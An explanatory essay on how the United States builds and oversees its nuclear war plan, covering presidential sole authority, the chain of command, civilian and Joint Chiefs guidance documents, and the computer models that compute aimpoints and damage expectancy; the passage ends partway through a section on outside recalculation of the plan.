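# Who Checks a Computer-Made Nuclear War Plan: Presidential, Civilian and Military Authority in the United States

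## What a nuclear war plan is and who has authority over it

A nuclear war plan is a set of attacks that military planners work out in peacetime so that a head of state can order one of them in a war. The American plan lists the places to strike, assigns weapons to them and sets when each weapon should arrive. From 1961 to 2003 it was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Since then it has been an operations plan (OPLAN), like those that other American commands keep for other wars. Officers and civilians write it at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha, Nebraska, where planners have used computers for the work since about 1960. Other computers process the first signs of an enemy attack, and still others transmit the president's order to the forces.

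The plan is secret. Much of what the public knows about its contents comes from *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, on how the Pentagon turned a president's policy into a list of strikes.

### What the plan contains

In 1991 the targets fell into four categories: nuclear forces, political and military leadership, other military forces, and the industry and economy that support a war. Examples included submarine bases, command posts, barracks, railway yards, oil refineries and steel production. Congress later ordered an update, and GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) found that the categories and the number of targets had changed significantly, though the details stayed classified.

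Planners start with a list of targets and choose aimpoints, the places on the ground where weapons are aimed, so that one explosion can damage one or more installations. They decide which land-based missile, submarine or bomber will deliver each weapon. They also plan the timing, because one nuclear explosion can interfere with the next weapon to arrive, and may change a launch time or a bomber's speed on its way in. In 1991 the American strategic force could carry 13,326 warheads and bombs, and a new plan took about 18 months to build.

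The president receives the plan as a menu of attack options, each a prepared strike with its own targets, weapons and timing. The 1991 plan included both major and small options. Written instructions from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set how many options there should be, what each should accomplish and under what circumstances a president might use it. Planners assigned all the targets of any one missile or bomber to a single option. Commanders kept some weapons in reserve so that the United States would still have some leverage after a nuclear exchange.

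According to the Congressional Research Service, the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president reportedly holds a book of prepared plans, and the president may pick one or, "time permitting", ask planners in Omaha for an alternative. If missiles were already in flight, there would hardly be time for that, and the president would be limited to the plans prepared months earlier.

The choice of what goes into the plan therefore matters, and officials are arguing about it in 2026. On August 5 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference near Omaha that a review of nuclear forces would look for more limited options, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). One of Colby's objections to larger strikes was that political leaders would probably refuse to order them, because the catastrophe would be out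 of all proportion to the dispute. A model that calculates damage to targets would not reveal this problem.

### Who commands, who advises and who passes the order on

The president sets out in writing what nuclear weapons are for and, broadly, how the country would use them. With help from Colby's civilian policy staff, the secretary of defense (Pete Hegseth in late 2026) expands this into instructions for the department. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs adds the detail that military planners need. The commander of Strategic Command, which is headquartered at Offutt, is then responsible for the plan itself. The Senate confirmed Richard Correll, a Navy officer, as commander in November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Strategic Command dates from 1992 and has its roots in the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based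 missiles. It also took over the work of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, which wrote the SIOP in Omaha during the Cold War.

American law separates the jobs of commanding forces, advising on their use and passing on orders. The present division comes from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Congress passed it after a failed hostage rescue in Iran, the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and the invasion of Grenada raised doubts about the chain of command.

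Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which now contains the Act's provisions, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the commander of a combatant command, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant command is a standing headquarters, such as Strategic Command, that conducts operations with forces from several services. Its commander has a duty to plan the use of those forces and to command them. For nuclear weapons, the officer responsible for writing the plan is therefore also the officer who would carry it out.

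The Joint Chiefs, who are the service heads plus a chairman and vice chairman, are outside this chain of command. The chairman is the president's principal military adviser and outranks every other officer, but under *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023), a chapter of the U.S. Code, the chairman "may not exercise military command" over any of the armed forces. A member who disagrees with the chairman's advice may submit a dissent, which the chairman must present together with the chairman's own view. The chairman must also provide for the review of contingency plans, which must conform to the policy of the president and the secretary, but this power of review includes no command over the people who wrote the plans.

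The president may send instructions to the commanders through the chairman, and the secretary may ask the chairman to oversee their activities, but under the U.S. Code neither role gives the chairman command authority. General Mark Milley, then chairman, wrote to Congress in September 2021 that in a nuclear launch the chairman is part of the "chain of communication", not the "chain of command". The chairman would join a conference to authenticate the president's order and make sure the president understood its implications.

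The president has sole authority to order nuclear use, meaning that no one else has to consent. The formal chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to Strategic Command in Omaha, but the secretary's approval isn't required, and the statute lets a president direct a different chain. The Congressional Research Service describes a launch order that goes straight from the president to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

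### How control came to the president

At first, no law gave Harry Truman the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and he barely used that power over the first two bombs. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the directive to bomb Japan went out in late July 1945 with the approval of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. It named four cities and ordered the Air Force to drop further bombs on them as the project staff made the weapons ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described the president's part as "noninterference".

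That changed on August 10, the day after Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote back by hand, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Truman told the cabinet the same day that atomic bombing would stop. One cabinet member wrote in a diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. Presidential control thus began with Truman halting an operation that was already running under a standing order.

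The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave presidential control a legal basis, though a narrower one than the White House later claimed. The Act transferred the bombs and their production from the Army to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president. The president could direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought necessary for national defense. In November 1950, after Truman told a press conference that use of the bomb in Korea was under active consideration, the White House issued a statement that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". But Knight-Boyle points out that the Act did not require the president's approval for each use once the military had a weapon.

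In practice, the president kept control of the decision to use nuclear weapons by keeping them in civilian custody. Bombs had no locks in those years, so anyone who held one could set it off. When the defense secretary, James Forrestal, raised the question of custody in July 1948, Truman answered that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Two months later the National Security Council adopted a formal policy that the decision belonged to the president. Custody passed to the military over time, but the rule about who may give the order remained. Its usual justification has since shifted from preventing nuclear use to making a fast response possible.

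### Where computers act

Computers are used at three points in this arrangement: building the plan, reporting an attack and transmitting the order. These tasks correspond to functions that American doctrine already separates. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, also distinguishes the president's authority over nuclear operations from NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the equipment, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. By one estimate, NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

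The automated part of planning is calculation. GAO found in 1991 that the staff in Omaha used one computer model to construct aimpoints where the smallest possible weapon would do the required damage, and another to estimate the damage from the planned strikes. People chose the installations to target and assigned the weapons, and presidents and secretaries of defense set the purpose. The models relied on people's estimates, such as how well a target could withstand blast, so a wrong estimate would affect the results even if the program had no fault.

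Warning is automated in a different way. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track objects coming over the horizon, and a central system combines the data to assess whether an attack is under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 identifies the main safeguard as the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. The assessment leads to an emergency conference, not directly to a launch. The president, the secretary, the chairman and other military leaders join the conference, where the president hears the options.

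The president gives an identifying code to show that the order is genuine. The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and hardened satellites and relay aircraft help it reach crews who may be under water or in the air. These communication links are automated, but the president still makes the decision and crews still have to act on the order. In a December 2024 law, Congress stated as policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision.

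Someone may find a planning error during the year and a half it takes to write the planning document. There is much less time once an attack begins. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast in half that. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the report of an attack, look through the options and decide. That is too little time to check the plan's calculations, so anyone who wants to know whether they are sound has to find out beforehand.

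### Two meanings of "check"

Checking a plan can mean finding out whether it is right or having the power to stop it, and an office can do one without being able to do the other. A plan is right if it follows the president's instructions, its figures are sound, and the strikes would do what the planners expect. Judging this requires access to the plan, the instructions and the calculations. Stopping a plan requires authority over the people who would carry it out, or physical custody of the weapons, which the civilian commission had in 1946.

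| Office | Finding out whether the plan is right | Being able to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| President | Sets the policy and hears briefings on the plan | Can refuse to order an attack |
| Secretary of defense and policy staff | Compare the plan with the instructions | Can press for changes beforehand; have no veto over a president's order |
| Chairman and Joint Staff | Review the plan for the military side | Can object to the plan; have no command over the forces |
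| Commander of Strategic Command | Writes the plan and knows its methods | Can advise against an order, but must carry out a lawful one |
| Congress and its auditors | Hear descriptions, seldom see the plan | Can change the law or refuse money |

GAO's auditors wrote the 1991 account without access to the policy documents or the details of the plan, and they conceded that this limited their ability to verify that the process worked as officials described. For the 2012 update, the Pentagon again withheld the plan and the key instructions, and supplied briefings and papers about them instead. The two audits are good evidence of what the official procedure was, but much weaker evidence that any particular plan was right.

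Officials with far more authority than an auditor have not always known more about the plan. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and fewer still understood how presidential guidance was turned into warheads and targets. The planners in Omaha had that knowledge. As a result, according to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), they worked for years without proper civilian scrutiny, and their plans ignored the limits and smaller options that presidents had asked for. Those presidents could have refused to order any attack, but refusing would not have added the missing options to the plan.

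Congress still depends on what the Pentagon chooses to show it. On November 24, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Hegseth requesting a classified briefing on the review that Colby had previewed in August, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. They asked him to answer their written questions by December 15.

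## How civilians and the Joint Chiefs instruct the planners

The planners in Omaha work from three documents, together called the employment guidance: a directive from the president, policy guidance from the secretary of defense and a nuclear annex from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Each should follow from the one above it. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2012 that the procedure had hardly changed since 1991, so the fuller 1991 account is still useful, although some of the documents have new names.

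### The president's directive

A new administration usually begins with a study across several departments, coordinated by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy. The president then decides on the policy and issues a directive. In 1991, GAO described these directives as generally quite broad and slow to change. The directive then in force dated from November 1981, when Ronald Reagan issued it, and George H. W. Bush had reaffirmed it soon after taking office in 1989.

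Reagan's directive required a range of attack options, a secure reserve force and communications that could survive an attack. It also covered the types of forces he wanted, general objectives and broad categories of targets. It left others to decide which installations to target, how many options to prepare and how much damage would be enough.

Some presidents gave more detailed instructions, and one earlier directive ordered the development of a particular weapon. In 1974, civilian defense officials used presidential guidance to make commanders develop options ranging from limited to major strikes (National Security Archive, 2020).

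The dates and contents of the later directives come from GAO's 2012 update, the Nuclear Information Project's *The Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP) Nuclear Supplement* (2005), and Mount and Kristensen's *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (2024).

| Directive | President | Some of what the public knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan | Range of attack options, reserve force, survivable communications |
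| November 1997 | Clinton | Text secret; new guidance from the secretary followed in 1999 |
| June 2002 | George W. Bush | Potential adversaries and scenarios; a plan structure that avoids an "all-or-nothing" response |
| 2013 | Obama | No intentional targeting of civilians; up to a third fewer deployed weapons would suffice |
| April 2019 | Trump | Conventional and nuclear planning combined "when appropriate" |
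| April 2024 (reported) | Biden | Ability to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time; more use of non-nuclear forces |

### The secretary's policy guidance

In 1991 the secretary's document was 14 to 18 pages long. Civilians in the Pentagon's international security policy office drafted it with the Joint Staff (the officers who work for the chairman), and the secretary approved it. The version in use that year dated from October 1987, when Caspar Weinberger signed it. His successors Frank Carlucci and Dick Cheney revised large parts of it, and officials said the president was informed of any significant change.

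In this document the secretary turned the president's broad aims into assumptions, objectives and limits for planners. For example, the secretary told them not to assume that communications would work perfectly in a war. The objectives stated the purpose of each type of attack and which kinds of industry counted as supporting a war. The secretary still left the choice of individual targets and weapons to the military.

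The chairman concurred in the document but did not sign it. The policy office tried to accommodate the chairman's views. If they still disagreed, the secretary, a civilian, received the draft with a memorandum describing their differences and settled the dispute. GAO gave no examples, so it is impossible to tell how often secretaries overruled chairmen or what the disputes were about.

Before changing the wording, the civilian staff also asked the planners in Omaha how they would interpret the new wording and how it would affect the plan. This was sensible, because a sentence that seemed clear in Washington might produce unexpected targets. But it also gave the planners a chance to argue against an instruction before the secretary approved it.

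### The chairman's annex

In 1991, the chairman's annex was Annex C of the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, the document in which the chairman assigns planning tasks to commanders. The annex was about 250 pages long, roughly 15 times the length of the secretary's guidance. The Joint Staff's plans directorate wrote it with the staffs of the commanders and the armed services. It has been called the Nuclear Supplement since 1996.

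Much of the extra length consisted of requirements that planners could apply directly. The annex set the number and purpose of the attack options. It also set damage criteria, which specify how badly an explosion must damage a target to put it out of action. Officials told GAO that by 2012 the annex also covered "constraints" (orders to do something) and "restraints" (orders not to do something). It left planners to choose the installations and assign the weapons.

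The Pentagon has released a 120-page version of the chairman's instructions from 1996, with nearly all the text removed but many headings intact. According to the Nuclear Information Project, the document contained nine planning assumptions, priorities for allocating weapons and 12 directives for the plan. Strategic Command then used a war game to predict how effective the new plan would be, measured against those 12 directives. A good result would have shown that the plan met the chairman's requirements, but someone would still have had to compare the directives with higher-level guidance to know whether the plan met the president's.

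It is unclear how closely civilians made that comparison. When Dwight Eisenhower's administration set up the planning staff in 1960, the secretary of defense had to approve the guidance the Joint Chiefs gave it. GAO's 1991 account describes no such approval for the annex. It does describe civilian staff checking a summary of the finished plan against the guidance, but by then the planners had applied the chairman's criteria to thousands of weapons.

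### Following one instruction down

The instruction to limit harm to civilians appears in some form at every level. In 2013 the Obama administration said that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects". Mount and Kristensen note that the Biden administration left out "civilian objects" in 2022 and the whole sentence in 2024. They think officials were probably just shortening the text, but warn that the omission may make it harder to tell whether a later administration has changed its reading of the law.

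The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) gives the public wording of President Biden's instructions. It requires all nuclear plans to comply with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how states may fight. It also says the United States should try to end any conflict at the "lowest level of damage possible" and on the best achievable terms. These two aims can conflict, since better terms might require more strikes, and the public summary gives no rule for choosing between them. Mount and Kristensen note that it also does not explain how anyone assesses compliance with the law.

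The secretary's 1991 guidance made harm to civilians a limit on targeting. Officials told GAO that this limit could keep even a strategically important installation out of a particular attack option. GAO's account gives no figure for how much harm would be enough to exclude a target.

The chairman's annex added damage criteria, which could work against that limit. If one weapon was not expected to do the required damage, planners could aim several at the same point. The 1996 annex had the headings "Constraints" and "Exceeding Limitations". The second heading suggests that planners could sometimes go beyond some limits, but the Pentagon withheld the text, including any rule about who had to agree to this.

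The 1996 annex listed 18 factors for planners to consider for strikes in a regional war. Six are still secret. The others include estimated deaths, both immediate and from fallout, the probability of success, the size of the attack and how the enemy would perceive American resolve. None of the released factors sets a maximum number of deaths. A planner could estimate a very high toll, decide that other factors outweighed it and still comply with the list.

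Someone also has to decide which targets count as civilian. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) contains ten papers released by the command, most of them written by its lawyers. A 2015 paper treated businesses that help a war effort only by paying taxes as normally civilian, but noted that some Pentagon handbooks described attacks on them as lawful and that experts disputed this. Before any such strike, the lawyers wanted intelligence on who owned the facility, its links to military operations, the expected advantage and the likely harm to civilians nearby.

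If a president forbids attacks on civilian objects, military lawyers and planners still have to decide whether a particular power station is one. Such decisions could affect a large part of the plan, since the target categories in 1991 included coal, basic steel, aluminum and electric power. The lawyers review targets as a routine part of planning.

Judging by the public evidence, most of the discretion passes to the military in the chairman's annex. Civilian officials say that planners must consider harm to civilians, but military officers write the criteria for weighing that harm against the destruction of a target. The secret parts of the secretary's guidance may set firmer limits, but GAO described that document as broad.

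### How much detail a president should give

A president has good reasons to keep the directive broad. Forces and targets can change while a plan is in effect, so a directive that named installations would soon be out of date. GAO reported in 1991 that such changes had been the main reason for revising the plan in the past, though changes in the guidance had more recently required revisions too. Planners are also better placed to see that a detailed order is impractical. And nobody can predict the exact crisis in which a president would use the plan. Biden's guidance therefore required both prepared plans that planners could adapt and the ability to develop new options during a crisis.

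But broad wording also lets other people decide what the president meant. Biden's requirement to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, for example, could mean being able to retaliate against all three. It could also mean being able to destroy enough of their nuclear weapons to limit the damage they could do to the United States, which would probably take a larger force. Mount and Kristensen argue that Biden could have ruled out the second reading and did not, so many officials will go on assuming that it applies. In 2026 Kadlec, a Pentagon official, told a congressional subcommittee that a new review was the first real opportunity to evaluate the threat and the numbers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

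The argument for breadth is convincing for targets and weapons, which planners know better than a president does, but much weaker for limits. Obama's sentence about civilians was short, yet a lawyer could use it to judge that a proposed target broke the rule. It is hard to see how a plan could fail the test of "lowest level of damage possible" when the planners themselves judge what is possible. Burr found that planners during the Cold War left out limits and smaller options that presidents had asked for. A president who wants a limit to survive three rounds of drafting has to word it so that someone outside the planning staff can tell when a plan breaks it.

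### When the documents fall out of step

A directive has no effect until the documents below it change. In May 2008 the secretary of defense issued new guidance with scenarios for particular countries, but the chairman's annex still dated from December 2004. Joint Staff officials told GAO that they should have updated the annex then, but had waited for the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a broad study of nuclear policy and forces. By 2012 they were waiting for a new presidential directive, which Obama issued in 2013.

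Each delay had a plausible reason, but for at least four years planners had scenarios from 2008 and damage criteria from 2004. The war plan dated February 2009 came from this period and was still in effect when the Federation of American Scientists' *Rewriting US Presidential Nuclear War Planning Guidance* called for a new directive. Nobody outside the government can say whether the mismatch put a wrong target in the plan. But anyone who knows the dates can see the mismatch without reading the secret texts, because nobody could have written an annex in 2004 to carry out guidance from 2008.

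*White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* (Kristensen, 2007) uses a military planning document to show that White House guidance after the attacks of September 2001 produced new options for striking regional states seeking weapons of mass destruction. These options entered the plan in March 2003, about 18 months after the attacks. But Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, did not issue new nuclear guidance until April 2004, and the chairman's new annex came eight months after that. Interim instructions may have filled the gap. If they did not, planners in Omaha acted on the president's policy before either of the two documents that should have interpreted it for them existed.

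Planning may also have changed before official texts did in the early 1990s. According to the Nuclear Information Project's *Doctrine for Joint Nuclear Operations*, Strategic Command began adapting its systems to target "rogue states" around the world before the military approved a joint doctrine for nuclear operations in 1993. By this account, the doctrine was written to fit planning already under way. But doctrine describes in general how forces operate and is separate from the employment guidance. Cheney had issued new guidance in November 1992 that directed planning against such states, so the planners had civilian authority by then. The last known presidential directive was still Reagan's, from the Cold War.

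Changes in guidance take time to reach the plan even when everyone updates their documents promptly. In 1991 officials saved significant changes for the next annual plan because they feared that inserting them into the current one could make it "unworkable". A president who issues a directive late in a term may leave office before it changes the plan. Biden reportedly signed his in April 2024, but the Pentagon had yet to put the new guidance into its own instructions and plans when it sent Congress the public summary that November. Mount and Kristensen observe that Biden's appointees would no longer be there to take part in the revisions.

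### The 2026 review

The Trump administration has begun to reconsider the guidance it inherited. Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on March 3, 2026, that there would probably be no formal posture review (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). He is instead leading a nuclear strategy review with Correll of Strategic Command (Arms Control Association, 2026, citing NBC News). In August Colby described a "relook at the employment guidance" and said the review would not be public (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

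The Arms Control Association reported in September that the review would inform an update to the president's directive. By early December the government had announced no new directive from 2025 or 2026, so Biden's is the latest known. NBC reported that the review would give less weight to limiting damage by destroying enemy nuclear forces. If the president adopts that change, it would help settle the question that Biden's wording left open. The change would also come from a review led in part by the officer who must carry it out.

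Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the president to report to Congress at least 60 days before implementing a different nuclear employment strategy. The report must describe the changes to the strategy, plans and options, and assess their effects on the nuclear posture. The secretary of defense must also brief the defense committees by March 15 each year. The law does not require the president to hand over the directive itself or to wait for Congress to approve it.

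## How computers turn the instructions into a plan

The chairman's annex sets the requirements, and the planners in Omaha must then fill each attack option with missions that crews can carry out. In 1991 a plan took 18 months to build, and a new one took effect every October 1. The staff therefore had to start each plan before finishing the last, while also making small changes to the plan in force.

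GAO described three overlapping phases of work: targeting, application and analysis. An older document, Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), describes some of the steps in more detail. Originally top secret, it recounts how the staff built SIOP-63, the plan in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

### From a list of places to a timetable of strikes

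Targeting started from an inventory of places of military interest. In the early 1960s, it listed about 12,000 installations in the Soviet bloc and China. Planners picked the ones that matched their guidance and kept the shorter list on computer tape. By 1991, the Defense Intelligence Agency managed the inventory.

The next step was to choose aimpoints. For SIOP-63, the staff used a computer to group neighboring installations into "target islands" and then find the fewest aimpoints that would meet the damage criteria. Inputs to the 1991 model included each installation's location, its hardness (how well it would withstand a nuclear explosion) and the required level of damage. They also included the weapons' yield (explosive power), accuracy and height of burst.

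In the application phase, planners turned each pairing of a weapon and an aimpoint into a mission. The 1964 history describes how they did this for a single bomber. A planner chose an aircraft, took an aimpoint from a priority list, studied the enemy defenses and drew a preliminary route. The planner then lowered the estimated chance of success to allow for everything that might go wrong. If the aircraft seemed unlikely to arrive, the planner tried to improve the mission, and if that failed, tried a different aircraft.

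SIOP-63 had 1,712 aircraft when it took effect in August 1962, and one aircraft could have different targets under different options. The staff began assigning forces to targets on January 10 of that year and had essentially finished by April 19. They put each mission on machine-readable cards and sent the cards to the commands that owned the aircraft, which wrote the detailed flight plans. When the commands returned the data in late May, the staff used a computer to resolve conflicts between the weapons' arrival times at their targets.

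Weapons from other plans could also interfere with those in the SIOP. NATO's commander in Europe had a separate nuclear plan, which the Omaha staff checked for overlaps. But France did not commit forces to NATO, and nobody compared French plans with the American one, so a timetable that the Omaha staff had cleared of conflicts might still have sent an American bomber toward a French explosion.

The model that estimated damage in the analysis phase left out weapons aimed at targets that could move, such as mobile missiles.

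The table shows how people and computers divided the work. The entry on timing comes from 1962, because GAO did not say how much of that step the later staff had automated.

| Step | What the computer did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Stored the target data | Which installations fitted the guidance |
| Placing aimpoints | Found points where the smallest weapon would do the required damage | How much damage to require and which limits to apply |
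| Assigning weapons | Supplied data on weapons and targets | Which weapon to use at each aimpoint |
| Routes and timing | Resolved timing conflicts | Routes, tactics and which missions were good enough |
| Projecting damage | Calculated the expected damage for each option | Which estimates to use and whether the result was acceptable |

### Damage expectancy

The main figure to come out of the analysis is damage expectancy, the probability that a target will suffer the required damage:

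Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Probability of arrival = survival before launch × reliability × penetration

Survival before launch is the chance that an enemy attack does not destroy the weapon first. Reliability is the chance that the weapon launches, flies and detonates as it should. Penetration is the chance that it gets through enemy defenses. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, the target's size and hardness, and the target's distance from the aimpoint.

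Planners still use this formula. Strategic Command also multiplies by the chance that the weapon will not hit high ground on its way in, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), a study of the command's June 2020 testing instruction.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A missile has a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch, a 0.90 chance of working and a 0.95 chance of getting past the defenses. Its probability of arrival is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.81. If it arrives, it has a 0.90 chance of doing the required damage. Its damage expectancy is therefore 0.81 × 0.90, or 0.73, which leaves a 0.27 chance of failure.

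If a planner adds a second identical missile, the target survives only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07, so damage expectancy rises to 0.93. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for a harder target.

| Missiles | Damage expectancy if probability of damage is 0.90 | Damage expectancy if probability of damage is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
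| 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With the original estimate, a 90 percent requirement takes two missiles per target and a 95 percent requirement takes three. Across 500 such targets, the stricter requirement would use 500 more weapons. If intelligence analysts then rate the targets as harder, and the probability of damage falls to 0.70, the planner needs three missiles per target for 90 percent and four for 95 percent, whether or not the enemy has reinforced the targets.

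GAO reported that the hardness estimates for some Soviet targets had changed several times, and that only one change followed Soviet work to strengthen the targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency made the other changes after weapons-effects tests, computer studies or new intelligence. Raising an estimate lowered the expected damage, which officers could treat as a reason to ask for better weapons or more of them.

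The required level of damage is also a choice. For SIOP-63 the Joint Chiefs prescribed a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and several other kinds of target. But planners could accept less if they had too few weapons, and could aim higher if they had weapons to spare. The standard therefore depended partly on the size of the arsenal, so meeting it was weak evidence that the arsenal was the right size.

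By 1991 the staff calculated a damage expectancy for each whole option, but no rule set a minimum. GAO explained that 60 percent meant a 60 percent probability of damaging any eligible target to the required level. Targets that escaped that level of damage could suffer anything from almost enough damage to none. Strategic Air Command's 1964 glossary described damage expectancy as the average result if the attack "were run many times". A real attack would happen once, and the average does not show which targets would survive it. Two options could both score 60 percent even if one left mostly railway yards standing and the other left mostly missile silos.

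### When weapons fail together

Multiplying 0.27 by 0.27 is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one missile does not make the failure of the other more likely. Missiles often share causes of failure. Two of the same type may contain the same faulty part, the same enemy attack may destroy both before launch, or both may hit a bunker that is deeper than the analysts thought.

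If all of the invented missile's 10 percent unreliability came from a design fault that would disable either every missile of that type or none of them, one missile would still have a damage expectancy of 0.73. But three missiles would reach only 0.89, instead of the 0.98 calculated earlier. No number of missiles could raise the figure above 0.90, because there would be a one-in-ten chance that they would all fail.

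In 1991, planners could assign weapons from different delivery systems, such as a missile and a bomber, to the same high-priority target. This helps if one type of missile has a fault, but not if the estimate of the target's hardness is wrong, because that error affects every weapon sent there.

Averages can hide the same problem. For SIOP-62, the first plan, the staff averaged the chance of a successful bombing run in daylight and good weather with the chance at night in bad weather. The representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands called the resulting factor invalid. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a bomber has a 0.9 chance in good conditions and a 0.3 chance in bad ones, which averages 0.6. If a planner treats two bombers as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.84. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is too high because both bombers would meet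 the same weather. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.99 in good conditions and 0.51 in bad ones, so if the two conditions were equally likely, the true chance would be 0.75.

### Who chooses the numbers

In 1961, officers from the services and the nuclear commands met in a policy committee to settle the numbers for SIOP-63. When they disagreed, General Thomas Power decided. Power directed the target planning staff and also headed Strategic Air Command, which supplied more than four-fifths of the plan's weapons.

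The committee's experts proposed assuming that 2.7 percent of missile warheads would be duds. Strategic Air Command's representative wanted 5 percent, and Power chose 2.7. For bombs, most members wanted 2 percent, but Power chose 5 because he thought crews might make mistakes. The members also disagreed about how accurately certain aircraft could bomb in all weather. Their estimates of the distance from the target within which half the bombs would fall ranged from 600 to 3,000 feet. Power let each command use its own figure.

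Some of the numbers had little evidence behind them. SIOP-62 had assumed that an aircraft crossing an area of unknown defenses had an extra 1 percent chance of loss for every 100 nautical miles. Strategic Air Command wanted to keep this factor, and most of the others on the committee wanted to drop it. As a compromise, Power set it at 1 percent for every 200 miles, up to a limit of 10 percent. This cut the expected loss on a 1,000-mile route from 10 percent to 5.

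There was also a "clobber factor" for the unknown hazards of flying low, but Power dropped it because an accurate figure was hard to determine. Dropping it amounted to estimating the losses from those hazards at zero. The figures for survival before launch came from an old intelligence estimate. Some members doubted that it was wise to use them, but Power believed the Joint Chiefs wanted them, and he planned to revise them when a new estimate arrived.

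Testing now provides better evidence for some of these factors. The instruction that Hayes studied requires the armed services to test new weapons and then to test enough each year to detect a decline in reliability or accuracy. Over time, the weapons they test should be a random sample of the deployed force. If a service cannot test enough, it must ask for a waiver and describe the risk. It must also keep records that explain test failures and any results left out, in enough detail for a reader to recalculate the figures.

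These records help a checker with clearance to see them. But test flights cannot show how many missiles would survive a Russian attack or get past Russian defenses, or how well a Russian bunker would withstand an explosion. Those estimates depend on intelligence and modeling, and they count for as much in the formula as the figures from tests.

The formula for damage expectancy also leaves out whether crews would receive a valid order and carry it out in time. Strategic Command requires the services to measure this separately but does not include it in weapon reliability. Hayes argues that the method may give commanders false confidence that strikes will go as planned. The omission does little harm when planners compare two weapons for the same target. It matters much more if a president takes "90 percent" as the chance that an order will succeed, particularly since an attack on communications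 could stop many crews at once from receiving the order.

A checker can learn more by asking who supplied each estimate, how old it is and what evidence supports it than by running the program again, which would not expose a wrong estimate. The checker can then change the doubtful estimates to see how much the plan changes, and needs to ask the same questions about factors that planners left out. GAO reported that planners and their support staff tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. Caution is understandable in any single estimate, but multiplying several cautious estimates together can lead to a plan with many more weapons than anyone would have chosen openly.

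Officials can also accept a result that breaks their own limits. The Joint Chiefs had limited the radiation that SIOP-63 could cause in friendly, neutral and Soviet-allied countries around the Soviet Union and China. Planners reduced the weapons' yields and raised the height of the explosions as far as they could, but under some conditions the calculated doses still exceeded the limits. The calculation did not include fallout from enemy weapons. The Joint Chiefs told the planners to keep trying, and the Joint Staff began to re-examine the limits. The Chiefs approved the plan anyway on June 19, 1962.

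### Repeating the calculation from outside

An independent group can test a plan by building its own model, as the Navy did in 1961 with a computer simulation of SIOP-62. Power rejected the Navy's conclusions because he thought its assumptions were unrealistic. He also complained that civilian organizations had taken part and might have learned the weaknesses of American forces, though the Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. Power stopped his own staff's hand-played war games of the plan and had the material destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans but still let commanders evaluate the parts that concerned them.

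Forty years later, researchers with no access to the plan made a rough version of the calculation. For *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, assembled a database of Russian targets from maps, satellite images, arms control declarations and declassified documents. They used commercial mapping software on personal computers to combine it with data on weapons, population and weather.

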